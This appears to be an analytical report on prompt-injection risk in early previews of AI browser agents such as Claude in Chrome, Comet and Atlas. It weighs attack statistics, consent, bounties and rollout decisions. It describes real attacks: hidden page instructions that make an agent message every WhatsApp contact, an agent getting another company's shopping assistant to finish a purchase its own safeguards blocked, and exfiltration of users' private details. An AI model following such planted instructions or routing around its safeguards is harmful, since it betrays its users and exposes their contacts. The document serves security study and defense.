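Public reports are a poor way to count losses from hijacks. A search of web pages can find planted instructions but can't show whether any agent followed them. The victim may notice nothing wrong, and the bank may see an ordinary payment from the customer's own browser. Developers are better placed to know, because they can compare their agents' logs with the complaints they receive. The low number of serious injections on the public web is still some evidence that the risk to ordinary users has been small so far. It is much weaker evidence about next year, because attackers can respond to the number of users and the value of their accounts.

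### Who the early users are

Early users may differ from later ones in how much they use the agent and how much they could lose. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied millions of people who used Perplexity's Comet between July 9 and October 22, 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Perplexity, so they had access to data that outsiders don't.

The people who could use Comet from July 9, most of them subscribers paying $200 a month or people from the waitlist, made up 4.3% of users but made 18.9% of the requests in which the agent took action. On average, they made nine times as many of these requests as people who got access on October 2, when Comet became free.

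Much of that gap probably comes from how long each group had access. The first group had 105 days before the study ended, and the last had 20. If everyone started on the first day they could, early users made about 1.7 times as many requests per day. They were also about twice as likely to use the agent at all during the study.

Early users plausibly have more valuable accounts, but the evidence is indirect. Across 100 countries, Yang and colleagues found a strong correlation between agent users per million people and GDP per capita (r = 0.85, both on a logarithmic scale). Studies of Claude and ChatGPT have found similar patterns, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026). The correlation shows that agent use is more common in richer countries, but not that the users are richer than their neighbors.

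About 28% of Comet's agent users worked in digital technology and 10% in finance, and 14% were software engineers. An engineer's accounts may give access to an employer's code and systems, which can be worth far more to an attacker than the engineer's own savings. In LayerX's demonstration, for example, the login credentials were for a code repository at work. However, the occupation figures cover all of Comet's agent users, most of whom joined after it became free, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure what anyone's accounts were worth.

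People who pay $200 a month for an AI subscription probably have more to lose than average. Suppose they run 1.7 times as many tasks as later users and lose three times as much per hijack. With the same defenses, each early user's expected loss is then about five times a later user's. The pilot of 1,000 users would do about as much harm as five ordinary hijacks, far less than the 1,000 hijacks from releasing the same agent to everyone. The early users' higher expected loss therefore matters more for whether the pilot is fair to them than for whether it reduces total harm.

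Early users may also be more careful or better at noticing when something is wrong, which would lower their risk.

### What early users agree to

A tester who accepts a risk should know roughly what it is. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try typical tasks with Operator and Manus for *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*. Participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often didn't match their expectations. The study was about usability, not security, but someone who misunderstands what an agent can do will have trouble judging what a hijacked one could do.

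Developers also differ in how much they tell people. Anthropic published attack success rates for its pilot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no agent-specific safety evaluation or outside testing for Comet, although Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection. Comet's early users could have known that such attacks were possible, but they had no published figure for how often the attacks worked.

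Users don't learn about particular unfixed flaws from a general warning, either. LayerX reported that OpenAI fixed the flaw LayerX had found in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic's attempted fix failed. Users of Claude or Comet would have learned none of this from the developer's warning.

Even a well-informed user has limited control over the risk. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection may work without direct input from the user. Users who choose carefully which websites to open still can't choose who emails them.

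Users can still decide which accounts to connect. In a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, quoted by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email and 31% to messaging apps, but only 20% to financial accounts. Not connecting financial accounts is sensible, but many services send password resets by email, so an agent that can read the inbox may help an attacker get into accounts the user never connected.

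Consent would also mean more if the developer paid for losses. How much a user recovers after a hijack depends on the developer's terms of service and, for a stolen payment, on the bank. Compensating testers could be quite cheap. In the example pilot, reimbursing a $10,000 loss from one hijack would cost the developer $10 per tester, while the subscription that Anthropic's testers needed cost at least $100 a month. After the wide release, the cost would fall to $1 per user, though the total would rise to $1 million.

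Such a promise would also give users a reason to report hijacks, which would help the developer count them. But it might make some testers less careful and attract false claims. Compensation can also replace stolen money, but it can't make leaked medical records private again.

### People who never agreed

A developer can warn its users and perhaps compensate them, but a hijack can also affect people the developer has never dealt with. The security company Zenity demonstrated this at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp*. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Instructions hidden on the newsletter's page made the agent open the user's signed-in WhatsApp account and send every contact the same message asking them to sign up too.

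WhatsApp wasn't at fault, and its encryption worked as intended. The contacts received a message from someone they knew, with no warning that an agent had written it and no reason to expect that one had.

Zenity had told OpenAI about its findings in January. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and that these also covered browsing in the new ChatGPT app. The researchers found more than 20 security issues across products from five companies and considered Atlas the best protected of those they tested.

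Because the message invited its recipients to visit the same page, the attack could spread. How far depends on how many of the contacts use a vulnerable agent:

new hijacks per hijack = contacts × share who use the agent × share who send it to the page × attack success rate

Suppose the user has 200 contacts, 10% of the contacts who have the agent send it to the page, and 10% of the attacks work. If 1% of the contacts have the agent, each hijack leads to an average of 0.02 more hijacks, and the attack soon dies out. If half of them have it, each hijack leads to an average of one more. If more than half have it, the attack can keep growing until somebody stops it.

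In this respect, a small release can prevent more harm than the formula for expected hijacks implies, because it reduces both the number of initial hijacks and how far each one spreads. The benefit is smaller if testers know one another, which is likely when many of them work in technology. All 200 contacts still receive the message, however few people have the agent.

In another test, Zenity got Atlas to add a shipping address to a signed-in Amazon account and put a tablet in the cart. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from buying the tablet. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. OpenAI's limits on Atlas evidently didn't control what another company's agent would do at Atlas's request.

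Other people can also be affected without receiving anything, because an agent that reads a user's inbox reads messages from friends, doctors and clients. If a tester has 300 correspondents, one hijack could expose messages from all of them. A pilot with 1,000 such testers could put 300,000 correspondents at risk, or fewer if some write to more than one tester.

Ordinary use can give the agent access to other people's messages. Anthropic reported that its staff had used early versions of Claude in Chrome to schedule meetings and draft replies to emails, both of which involve such messages. A tester who follows the advice to keep the agent away from their own financial and medical information may still let it read a friend's account of an illness.

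An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. The OECD working paper *Economics of Malware* found that internet companies and users often had good reasons to improve security, but that some of their decisions left significant costs to others. A preview can do the same, because the tester gets the help and the developer gets the data, but neither has to count losses to people the tester corresponds with when deciding whether the risk is worth taking.

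A defender of previews could answer that anyone who sends an email already takes some risk, because recipients forward messages, choose weak passwords and fall for phishing. Most people accept this without discussing it, and an agent in the inbox may add little risk if hijacks are rare. This reply is fair for an agent as safe as an ordinary email program but less convincing for a preview. The developer has restricted access partly out of concern that the agent isn't ready for everyone, and correspondents can't tell which of the people they write to have joined.

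The developer could reduce the problem by having testers connect a new mailbox containing only messages from people who have agreed to take part, though it would learn less than it would from real inboxes.

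## Do previews produce attack data that improves the defenses?

Anthropic wanted its pilot to find attacks that its own tests had missed. It can do so only if the testers' agents encounter attacks and somebody notices. Attackers have little reason to target 1,000 people, so the agents in a small pilot may encounter almost no attacks.

### What ten injections can show

In the earlier invented example, 1,000 testers met ten injections between them. Suppose all ten failed. If each injection has a chance *p* of working, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

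(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten injections, *p* comes to about 26%. An agent that follows one injection in four could still have produced this perfect record.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives the bound for larger numbers. Taking natural logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes the 300 failed injections calculated earlier, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. (For ten injections the shortcut gives 30%, which is a bit too high because *p* isn't small.)

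Ten injections are also too few to show whether the defenses have improved. At the 11.2% attack success rate from before Anthropic's pilot, an agent would resist all ten about 30% of the time. At the 1.4% rate Anthropic measured three months later on a different test, it would resist all ten about 87% of the time.

The rule of three assumes that the injections are independent and equally likely to work. Three hundred copies of one email are closer to a single test than to 300, because an agent that resists the email once will probably resist it again.

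### Planting harmless injections

A developer could plant its own prompt injections where the agents of consenting testers will read them, rather than wait for criminals to supply them. Each injection would have a harmless goal, such as making the agent open a blank page that the developer controls. Many employers test their staff in a similar way, by sending them fake phishing emails.

If a pilot planted one injection per week for each of 1,000 testers, it would test more than 300 injections in three days and 4,000 in four weeks. If none of the 4,000 worked, the success rate for injections like these would probably be below 0.08%, provided they were varied enough to count as separate tests.

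Planting injections would also solve the problem that a developer learns only about the real attacks it detects. A monitor doesn't log an injection it fails to recognize, and a hijacked agent's answer may show no sign of the attack. The attacks a developer collects from ordinary use are therefore likely to be the ones its defenses already recognize. If the developer plants the injections, it knows exactly which tasks contain one, so it can count the ones its defenses miss. It can also see whether users reject the hijacked action when the agent asks them to confirm it.

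Planted injections can't reveal attacks the developer hasn't thought of, though, or how often criminals target its users. Their main use would be to check whether laboratory results hold for distracted users doing real tasks in real inboxes.

### Attacks that developers found themselves

When a new prompt injection succeeds against a current Claude model, Anthropic adds it to a library used to train later models and the safeguards around them. The attacks come from the company's automated attackers, outside red-teamers and real-world monitoring, but Anthropic hasn't said how many come from each. Even if we knew how many came from monitoring, we couldn't tell how useful the preview was, because monitoring continued after every paying customer had access.

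In November 2025, Anthropic said it had improved Claude's defenses since the start of the pilot by rewarding Claude during training for refusing injections in simulated web pages, improving its classifiers and employing people to attack the agent. It didn't attribute any improvement to an attack on one of the pilot's users. But companies have reasons not to publicize such attacks, so they may still have contributed.

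OpenAI says the automated attacker that prompted its December 2025 update to Atlas is a language model. The company used reinforcement learning to train it to find attacks. In this method, a system tries many approaches and receives a reward for the ones that work.

The attacker can test an injection in a simulator before settling on a final version. The simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns the agent's reasoning and actions, including the point where the attempt failed. The attacker then revises the injection and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker better at this whole process from one search to the next.

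OpenAI lets the attacker read the agent's full reasoning, an advantage criminals lack because the company hides that reasoning from outsiders. OpenAI reports that the attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it was failing to resist and sent the new model to all Atlas users. The records of successful attacks also helped the company improve its monitoring and the agent's standing instructions, and none of this work required an early user to encounter an attack.

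A month earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, since an automated attacker can find some attacks that people miss without being better overall. Neither company published enough detail for outsiders to compare the two methods.

OpenAI can still learn from attacks on real users. If it sees criminals using a new technique, it can give that technique to the automated attacker and look for variations. But a large user base is more likely to encounter the technique early than the few users in a small preview.

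### Attacks that outsiders found

The security researcher Johann Rehberger paid $200 for a month of Operator during its preview. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, he describes how he got the agent to collect private details from websites where the user was signed in and pass them to a page he controlled. The details included email addresses, home addresses and phone numbers. The attack worked on several sites, including Booking.com and *The Guardian*. His attempts to make Operator change account information mostly failed because it asked for confirmation first.

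Some of Rehberger's attempts set off OpenAI's injection monitor. He waited a few days to see whether the company would use those attempts to improve the monitor, then tried again, and his attacks often still worked. He had refined them, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI had ignored the earlier attempts. He then sent the company his findings, with videos. The demonstrations stopped working about two weeks later, but OpenAI didn't tell him what it had changed.

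The preview gave OpenAI the data it was supposed to produce, a new attack by an outsider on the live product. But the fix seems to have depended on the outsider reporting the attack. OpenAI can update the monitor within a day when it knows what to look for, as it did after one red-teaming session. One case isn't enough to tell how often the company misses attacks in its logs, but it suggests that recording attacks isn't enough to improve the defenses.

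Brave found the flaw in Comet in July 2025, while the product was still in limited release. Brave was comparing existing browser agents with the one it was planning. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrate that an attacker could take over a user's Perplexity account by posting a comment on a public forum. The user only had to ask Comet to summarize the page.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity made a first fix within two days. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. On August 13 the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its account a week later. Brave then tested Comet again, concluded that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and reported it a second time. Perplexity maintains that it has fixed the flaw.

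Brave's retests were arguably as useful as its discovery, since Perplexity could otherwise have assumed its first fix was complete. Brave also competes with Perplexity, which gave it a reason to examine Comet closely and publicize what it found.

### Does a paywall keep researchers out?

A high price probably keeps out more unpaid researchers than serious attackers. The $200 fee didn't stop Rehberger, and a company like Brave can easily afford it, but it is a bigger obstacle for a student or hobbyist, who may find nothing and never earn the money back. A criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars can treat the fee as a business expense.

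A waitlist can be worse for researchers than a paid tier, because they can't pay to skip the wait. If Anthropic had chosen its first 1,000 testers at random from a long list, most researchers on it would have had to wait. The limit would also have kept out most attackers, but only while the group stayed small.

Losing even a few researchers could matter a lot, because Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of their competition. A developer could avoid the problem by giving security researchers free access through a separate program while keeping the general preview small. It could also pay them for what they find.

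### Bounties and competitions find far more attacks

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its product. In a public attack competition, many people try to break several models in prepared scenarios, often for prizes. Either can produce far more attacks in weeks than a small preview is likely to receive in years.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, so the organizers paid less than $5 in prizes per successful attack. If one in 10,000 tasks contained an injection, users of a browser agent would have to run about 2.7 billion tasks to encounter 272,000 injections.

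Participants also showed no sign of running out of ideas, as successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts until the end. The organizers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI systems.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, even larger competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly by the user. The collected attacks also worked on models outside the competition.

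The organizers turned attacks from that competition into a standard test, which Anthropic used for several generations of models. Anthropic later retired it because Claude models had come to score too well for it to distinguish between them. Its replacement uses 1,130 attacks from a newer competition. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Competitions can therefore supply attacks that developers use to measure progress, without putting a customer's account at risk.

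Competitions don't test everything that protects a customer. In 2026, Anthropic took part in a one-week "live bug bounty", which was in practice a competition with 11 scenarios and hidden model names. Of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, 0.19% worked, compared with 14.29% for the weakest model. But the Claude models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and the scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tools, not the browser extension.

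A bounty on the product would cover the confirmations, the monitors and the browser. Rehberger's work on Operator was similar, except that he paid OpenAI for access. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic had a live bounty for prompt injection. OpenAI's bounty covered biological risks.

### Anthropic's figures from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published more figures on its browser agent than any other developer has on its own. Besides the tests before the pilot that gave 23.6% and 11.2%, it tested four browser-specific attack types. The new safeguards reduced the success rate of those attacks from 35.7% to zero.

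In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the start of the pilot, and 1.4% with the improved ones. Anthropic still called a rate of 1% a "meaningful risk".

By February 2026, Anthropic had expanded the test to 389 scenarios with ten attempts in each. The same model, protected by the November safeguards, now failed on 0.21% of attempts, according to the system card for Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's report on that model's safety tests).

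Anthropic then asked professional red-teamers for stronger attacks, and the results looked very different. The table lists the main figures for the browser agent.

| Published | Attacks | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | 123 prepared cases | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Nov 2025 | Automated, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Feb 2026 | Automated, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.5 | 5.06% | 0.21% (November safeguards) |
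| Aug 2026 | From professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (November safeguards) |
| Aug 2026 | From professional red-teamers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (newest safeguards) |
| Aug 2026 | From professional red-teamers | Fable 5 | — | 0.3% (newest safeguards) |

Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no failures with the newest safeguards. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that they were all in low-severity scenarios.

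### Why the figures don't form one curve

Anthropic changed the test several times between the results of 23.6%, 11.2%, 1.4% and 0%, and it changed more than the attacks. The figures therefore don't establish that the problem was steadily disappearing.

The August and November 2025 tests used the Chrome extension. For the latest figures, from August 2026, Anthropic ran the models inside Cowork, whose software gives Claude its tools and instructions differently. The November test ran without extended thinking, a setting that lets Claude reason at length before it acts, while the August 2026 tests ran with thinking enabled. On the test with the red-teamers' attacks, unprotected Opus 4.8 failed 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without it.

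The percentages also depend on which attacks are counted. In November, Anthropic counted only the attacks that Claude encountered, because different models take different routes through a website. It chose the environments for the latest test so that the model would always encounter the attack. Even so, Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the newer models did, so its 17.6% is a share of a smaller total.

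Anthropic also changed how it decides whether an attack has worked. In November, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the attacks. It rarely missed a successful attack but sometimes counted a failed one as a success, according to the system card for Opus 4.5. The 1.4% figure may therefore be too high. By February, a program inside each test environment checked whether the harmful action had happened. This change may explain part of the fall to 0.21%.

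Comparisons within a single test avoid most of these problems. In November, Anthropic also tested the older Sonnet 4, which failed 10.7% of the time with the original safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones. Opus 4.5 failed 1.4% of the time with the new safeguards. Most of the measured improvement during the pilot therefore came from better safeguards.

### What 1.4% and 16.7% imply together

The November safeguards cut Opus 4.5's failure rate by about 80% against the automated attacker, but by only about 5%, from 17.6% to 16.7%, against the professional red-teamers' attacks. The classifiers had evidently learned to recognize the kinds of injection in Anthropic's own tests, but they missed nearly all of the ones that people later designed to be harder.

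The agent's best published score, 1.4%, was accurate for the attacks Anthropic had at the time, but it greatly understated how often a skilled attacker could succeed. Anthropic expanded access to all Max subscribers the same day it published the figure. The red-teamers' attacks came later, so nobody knows whether criminals could have produced equally effective ones in November, when customers received the agent.

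Something similar happened in Anthropic's tests of computer use, in which Claude operates a whole desktop. In November 2025, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts. Three months later, Anthropic used a stronger automated attacker, which succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of single attempts. With 200 attempts, it succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. With safeguards on, those rates were 17.3% and 64.3%.

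So a score of zero may mean that the test has become too easy. Anthropic draws the same conclusion, and it retired its first browser test when the newest models stopped failing it. The red-teamers' test is better, but a zero on it may also mean that it has become too easy.

The system card for Opus 5 describes what appears to be the same test, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts in each. With the newest safeguards on, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.23%. But attempts on the same scenario have a lot in common, so it is safer to count each scenario once, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3%. Either bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

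According to Anthropic's safety guide for Claude in Chrome, attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time with Opus 4.8, which matches one success in 1,290 attempts. Anthropic also warns in the guide that new attacks may fall outside what it has tested, and this warning matters more to users than the success rate.

The defenses have nevertheless improved since November 2025. The newest models and safeguards together have brought the success rate close to zero on attacks that the old safeguards barely reduced, and Anthropic kept the test environments out of Claude's training. For some models, most of the protection comes from the safeguards. Without them, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, almost as many as against Opus 4.8, but none succeeded once Anthropic switched them on. The safeguards now include a classifier that checks Claude's actions as well as one that scans what it reads,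 so an attack has to get past both.

Anthropic can also improve the protection without changing the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's first results for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, the model failed on 0.5% of attempts with safeguards on. In later system cards, with updated safeguards, the figure is 0.08%.

It is much less clear how much the pilot contributed to this progress. The attacks in Anthropic's published tests came from automated systems and professionals, and the company hasn't named one that it first saw in a preview user's browser. The most revealing attacks, which took Opus 4.5's failure rate back up to 16.7%, came from people hired to find them. The pilot may have added examples to the training library, but there is no public evidence that it was the main source.

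Other developers have published even less evidence on this question. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave one score for prompt injection, 0.963 on a scale where higher is better. The score covered known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, but not browsing. Google gave no figure for Gemini 3. Without results on the same test from before and after a preview, outsiders can't tell whether the early users of Operator or auto browse helped make those products safer.

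### What ordinary use teaches

A preview is much better at revealing false alarms than attacks, because every harmless task can trigger a false alarm. The 1,000 testers in the example run 100,000 tasks and encounter ten injections. If a monitor wrongly interrupts one task in 300, the developer will see about 333 false alarms, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within roughly 11%.

Attack competitions can't provide this information, since participants are always attacking. A laboratory also can't easily imitate the odd but innocent things in people's inboxes, such as an employer's message telling staff to delete old emails.

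Anthropic did use production data in this way. Its February 2026 system card reports that updated safeguards produced 15 times fewer false alarms in production traffic than the November ones. The updated safeguards also let through slightly more attacks. Opus 4.5's failure rate rose from 0.21% to 0.40% of attempts, and Opus 4.6's rose from 0.03% to 0.08%. The Opus 4.6 increase, from one scenario to three out of 389, could be chance. Anthropic seems to have accepted a small possible loss of security in exchange for far fewer interruptions, and it needed real traffic to measure that gain.

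Fewer false alarms can make users safer, because people who receive few warnings are more likely to read them and less likely to turn the safeguard off. A company can learn about some false alarms from its own employees before involving customers. Anthropic staff who tried early versions of Sonnet 5, for example, complained that it was too quick to suspect prompt injection.

Previews can also show whether people understand what the agent asks them. Rehberger found that most of Operator's warnings were generic and didn't identify the suspicious content, and that the agent sometimes paused for 20 seconds or more before showing one. Anthropic hoped its pilot would show how people wanted to work with Claude, which would help it design better permission controls. A thousand users should be plenty for this, because each chooses how to work with Claude every day.

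But data on what users want can't show what is safe to allow. During the pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from financial sites, but according to its current safety guide, Claude now asks for permission before opening them. A preview could have shown how often users ran into the block and how much it annoyed them. To find out whether a hijacked Claude could do serious damage once a user gives permission, Anthropic would need people to attack it on such sites, which they could do in dummy accounts.

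## Is access widened because the defenses are ready?

A developer that widens access because its defenses are ready should be able to show that they are. Outsiders can check whether the developer set a condition for widening access beforehand, whether it published a measurement of its defenses, whether it had fixed the flaws researchers reported, and whether it gave the agent new powers at the same time. Tests done before the agent gained those powers don't cover what it can do with them.

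The table gives the answers for seven releases. "None known" leaves open that the developer has something it hasn't made public.

| Release | Condition set beforehand | Measurement published | Reported flaws still open | New powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, Sept 2025: 10,000 users, then the whole waitlist | Yes, without a number | None known | None known | Long tasks, several tabs, help with Gmail |
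| Claude in Chrome, Nov 2025: all Max subscribers | Yes, without a number | Yes: 1.4% for the best model | None known | Scheduled tasks, approval of whole plans |
| Claude in Chrome, Dec 2025: all paid plans | Yes, without a number | No new figure known | Unclear: outsiders reported one that month | Recorded workflows, control from the desktop app |
| Claude in Chrome, Aug 2026: general availability | Yes, without a number | Yes: 0–0.3% for recent models | Two in July, no fix known | Automatic approval |
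| Comet, Oct 2025: free to all | None known | None known | Two reported by outsiders | Background assistant for paying users |
| Atlas agent mode, Oct 2025: launch to three paid tiers | None known | None known | None specific, but OpenAI called the problem unsolved | Works in the user's own browser |
| Chrome auto browse, Oct–Dec 2026: India, then AI Plus | None known | None known | Unclear: Zenity reported hijacking Gemini in August | None announced |

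Only Anthropic both set a condition and published a measurement, and it did so for two of the four times it widened access. None of the seven releases does well on all four criteria.

### Most users got Claude in Chrome before the hardest tests

In August 2025, Anthropic wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. It widened access twice within the next five weeks, but it isn't known to have published a new rate either time.

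Anthropic reported in November that 10.8% of attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with the safeguards used at the start of the pilot. That model became the extension's default on the day the rest of the waitlist got access. Unless Anthropic had already improved the safeguards by then, about one attack in ten would still have worked. Anthropic had tied wider access to stronger safety measures, though it could fairly reply that this was still a limited preview and that it had promised to expand gradually.

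The November widening has better support, because Anthropic published its results the same day. However, the 1.4% was for Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5, the extension's default since October, did worst of the four models with the new safeguards, at 2.4%. Max subscribers could pick a stronger model, but Pro subscribers, who got the extension in December, were limited to Haiku 4.5, at least by early 2026. The cheapest plan therefore seems to have come with the model that was easiest to hijack in Anthropic's own test.

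The extension had more than 3 million users while still in beta, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. The original pilot was about 3,000 times smaller. Over the pilot, the rate on the November test fell about eightfold, from 10.7% (Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards) to 1.4%. If beta users used the agent and encountered injections as often as the original pilot users did, expected hijacks would have risen almost 400-fold.

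To keep that number constant, Anthropic would have needed an attack success rate of about 0.0036%. By the rule of three, showing this would have taken more than 80,000 injection attempts, all of them unsuccessful. That standard is too strict, since the product's benefits also grow with the number of users. But "much closer to zero" is an incomplete condition because it addresses the risk to each user without accounting for how many users there will be.

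Anthropic used much harder attacks for the tests it published with general availability. But @IT reports that the red-teamers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could adapt to the newer models and safeguards might succeed more than 0–0.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* mentions that outside experts also tried to get dangerous actions past the new automatic check, but it doesn't give their results.

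These tests also don't cover flaws in the software around the model. Security researchers at Koi found that a malicious website could silently give Claude instructions through the extension, without a click from the user. They reported the flaw in December 2025, the month every paying customer got access, and Anthropic fixed it in January.

In May 2026, the security firm Manifold reported two more flaws, both connected to Anthropic's fix for an earlier one. A malicious browser extension could use them to make Claude act without approval and read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This is harder than attacking with a planted email, because the attacker must first get the extension onto the user's computer. Manifold said in July that both flaws still worked after eight new versions, according to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar*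 (2026). Anthropic didn't mention them when it declared general availability five weeks later, and there is no known report of a fix before then.

### Is automatic approval progress?

Critics can point to automatic approval as a clear case of normalization. During the pilot, Anthropic didn't recommend letting Claude act without asking. A year later, Claude approves its own actions by default in the side panel. Although Anthropic has taken over much of the supervision, it still tells users that they "remain responsible for all browser actions", including messages Claude sends.

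The best argument for automatic approval is that the alternatives are worse. Users can choose between three modes. With manual approval, they review Claude's plan or its individual actions. With automatic approval, a classifier reviews each action and blocks any that look unsafe, and if it keeps blocking them, Claude goes back to asking the user for approval. In the third mode, which used to be called "Act without asking", nothing checks Claude's actions. People who were tired of approving actions could already use that mode, and for them automatic approval adds a check. Manual approval isn't very reliable either. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, the automatic checker caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

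The evidence from the coding agent may not fully apply to the browser, because the checker in Claude Code doesn't receive the pages or files the agent has read. The browser's checker can receive the latest screenshot, according to the safety guide. This gives it more information for judging an action, but can also expose it to text that an attacker put on the page.

The check also uses more of a subscriber's usage limit than the other modes do, which gives heavy users a reason to choose the mode with no checks.

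Anthropic kept some limits that apply in every mode. For example, Claude isn't allowed to permanently delete emails, which a malicious email got it to do in one of the first tests. The permissions guide doesn't explain whether anything other than the model enforces this. The guide also prohibits purchases, but Anthropic's announcement of the new side panel says Claude asks first. Around general availability, Anthropic also gave Cowork a browser with no access to the tabs, bookmarks or passwords in the user's main one, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Cowork ha un browser dedicato su desktop*.

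On balance, automatic approval looks more like progress than normalization, since it replaced human checks that didn't work well and Anthropic tested it on hard attacks. The gap between Anthropic's marketing and its safety advice is more troubling. Anthropic promotes the extension for use on internal dashboards and vendor portals with the customer's existing logins. Yet its safety guide strongly advises against using the extension for work accounts with sensitive company data, or on sites that contain other people's personal information. Some dashboards hold nothing sensitive, but avoiding other people's personal information would rule out almost any inbox. Either the advice is too cautious or the defenses aren't ready for the uses Anthropic advertises.

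### Comet, Atlas and auto browse

Perplexity made Comet free to everyone six weeks after Brave published a first flaw in the browser and one day after Brave reported another. Chaikin and Sahib made the second flaw public on October 21 in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. LayerX had found a separate way to steal emails and calendar entries, and said Perplexity dismissed its report as having "no security impact", according to BetaNews' *Perplexity releases AI web browser, Comet, for free; security warnings follow*.

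A day is very little time to fix a flaw, so the timing of Brave's second report doesn't prove that Perplexity was careless. But Perplexity could have postponed the launch, and a rule against widening access while serious vulnerability reports were unresolved would have required it to. Instead, it presented the free release as a response to demand. PPC Land (2025) reports that millions of people had joined the waitlist, and Perplexity claimed that no other AI product that year was in such demand.

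OpenAI opened the agent in Atlas to the Plus, Pro and Business plans on the first day, which left little room to widen access later. It had been more careful with Operator, keeping Plus subscribers out until it was confident about safety. Operator and ChatGPT agent had given OpenAI nine months of experience, and it could argue that they were the trial for Atlas. But Operator hadn't worked in the user's own signed-in browser, so the trial didn't cover one of the most dangerous parts of Atlas.

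OpenAI may also have learned from Perplexity's limited release. Sahib claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas. Brave has an interest in taking credit, but if the claim is right, research on Comet's flaws helped protect OpenAI's customers.

Unlike the other expansions, Google's extension of auto browse to India and to a cheaper plan came with no announced new powers, so new powers couldn't explain any later increase in incidents. Google also fixed a serious flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel in early January 2026, a few weeks before it launched auto browse. According to Unit 42, which found the flaw, it could have let a malicious browser extension use the victim's camera and microphone and read local files.

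But Google isn't known to have set any condition for widening access to auto browse, or to have published an attack success rate for it. When Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, announced the extension to AI Plus, he described using the agent to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages and asked people to tell him about any issues. He gave no security reason for the timing in his post, which McNeal quotes.

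In India, auto browse works only on devices set to English, with more languages planned. Google warns users there that pages can contain instructions meant to manipulate the agent, and relies partly on them to approve sensitive actions. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, advises readers to read every confirmation prompt, because "a habit of tapping 'yes' defeats it".

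### Price tiers may have little to do with safety

Most of these restrictions have a simpler, commercial explanation. An agent may have to run its model many times to finish one task, which is expensive, so a developer can use price tiers to limit computing use and sell subscriptions.

Google's quotas fit this explanation well. At launch, someone who used the full quota paid about 3.3 cents per task on the $20 plan (20 tasks a day) and 4.2 cents on the $250 plan (200 a day), ignoring everything else the plans include. OpenAI's message limit for ChatGPT agent was also ten times as high on Pro as on the other paid plans.

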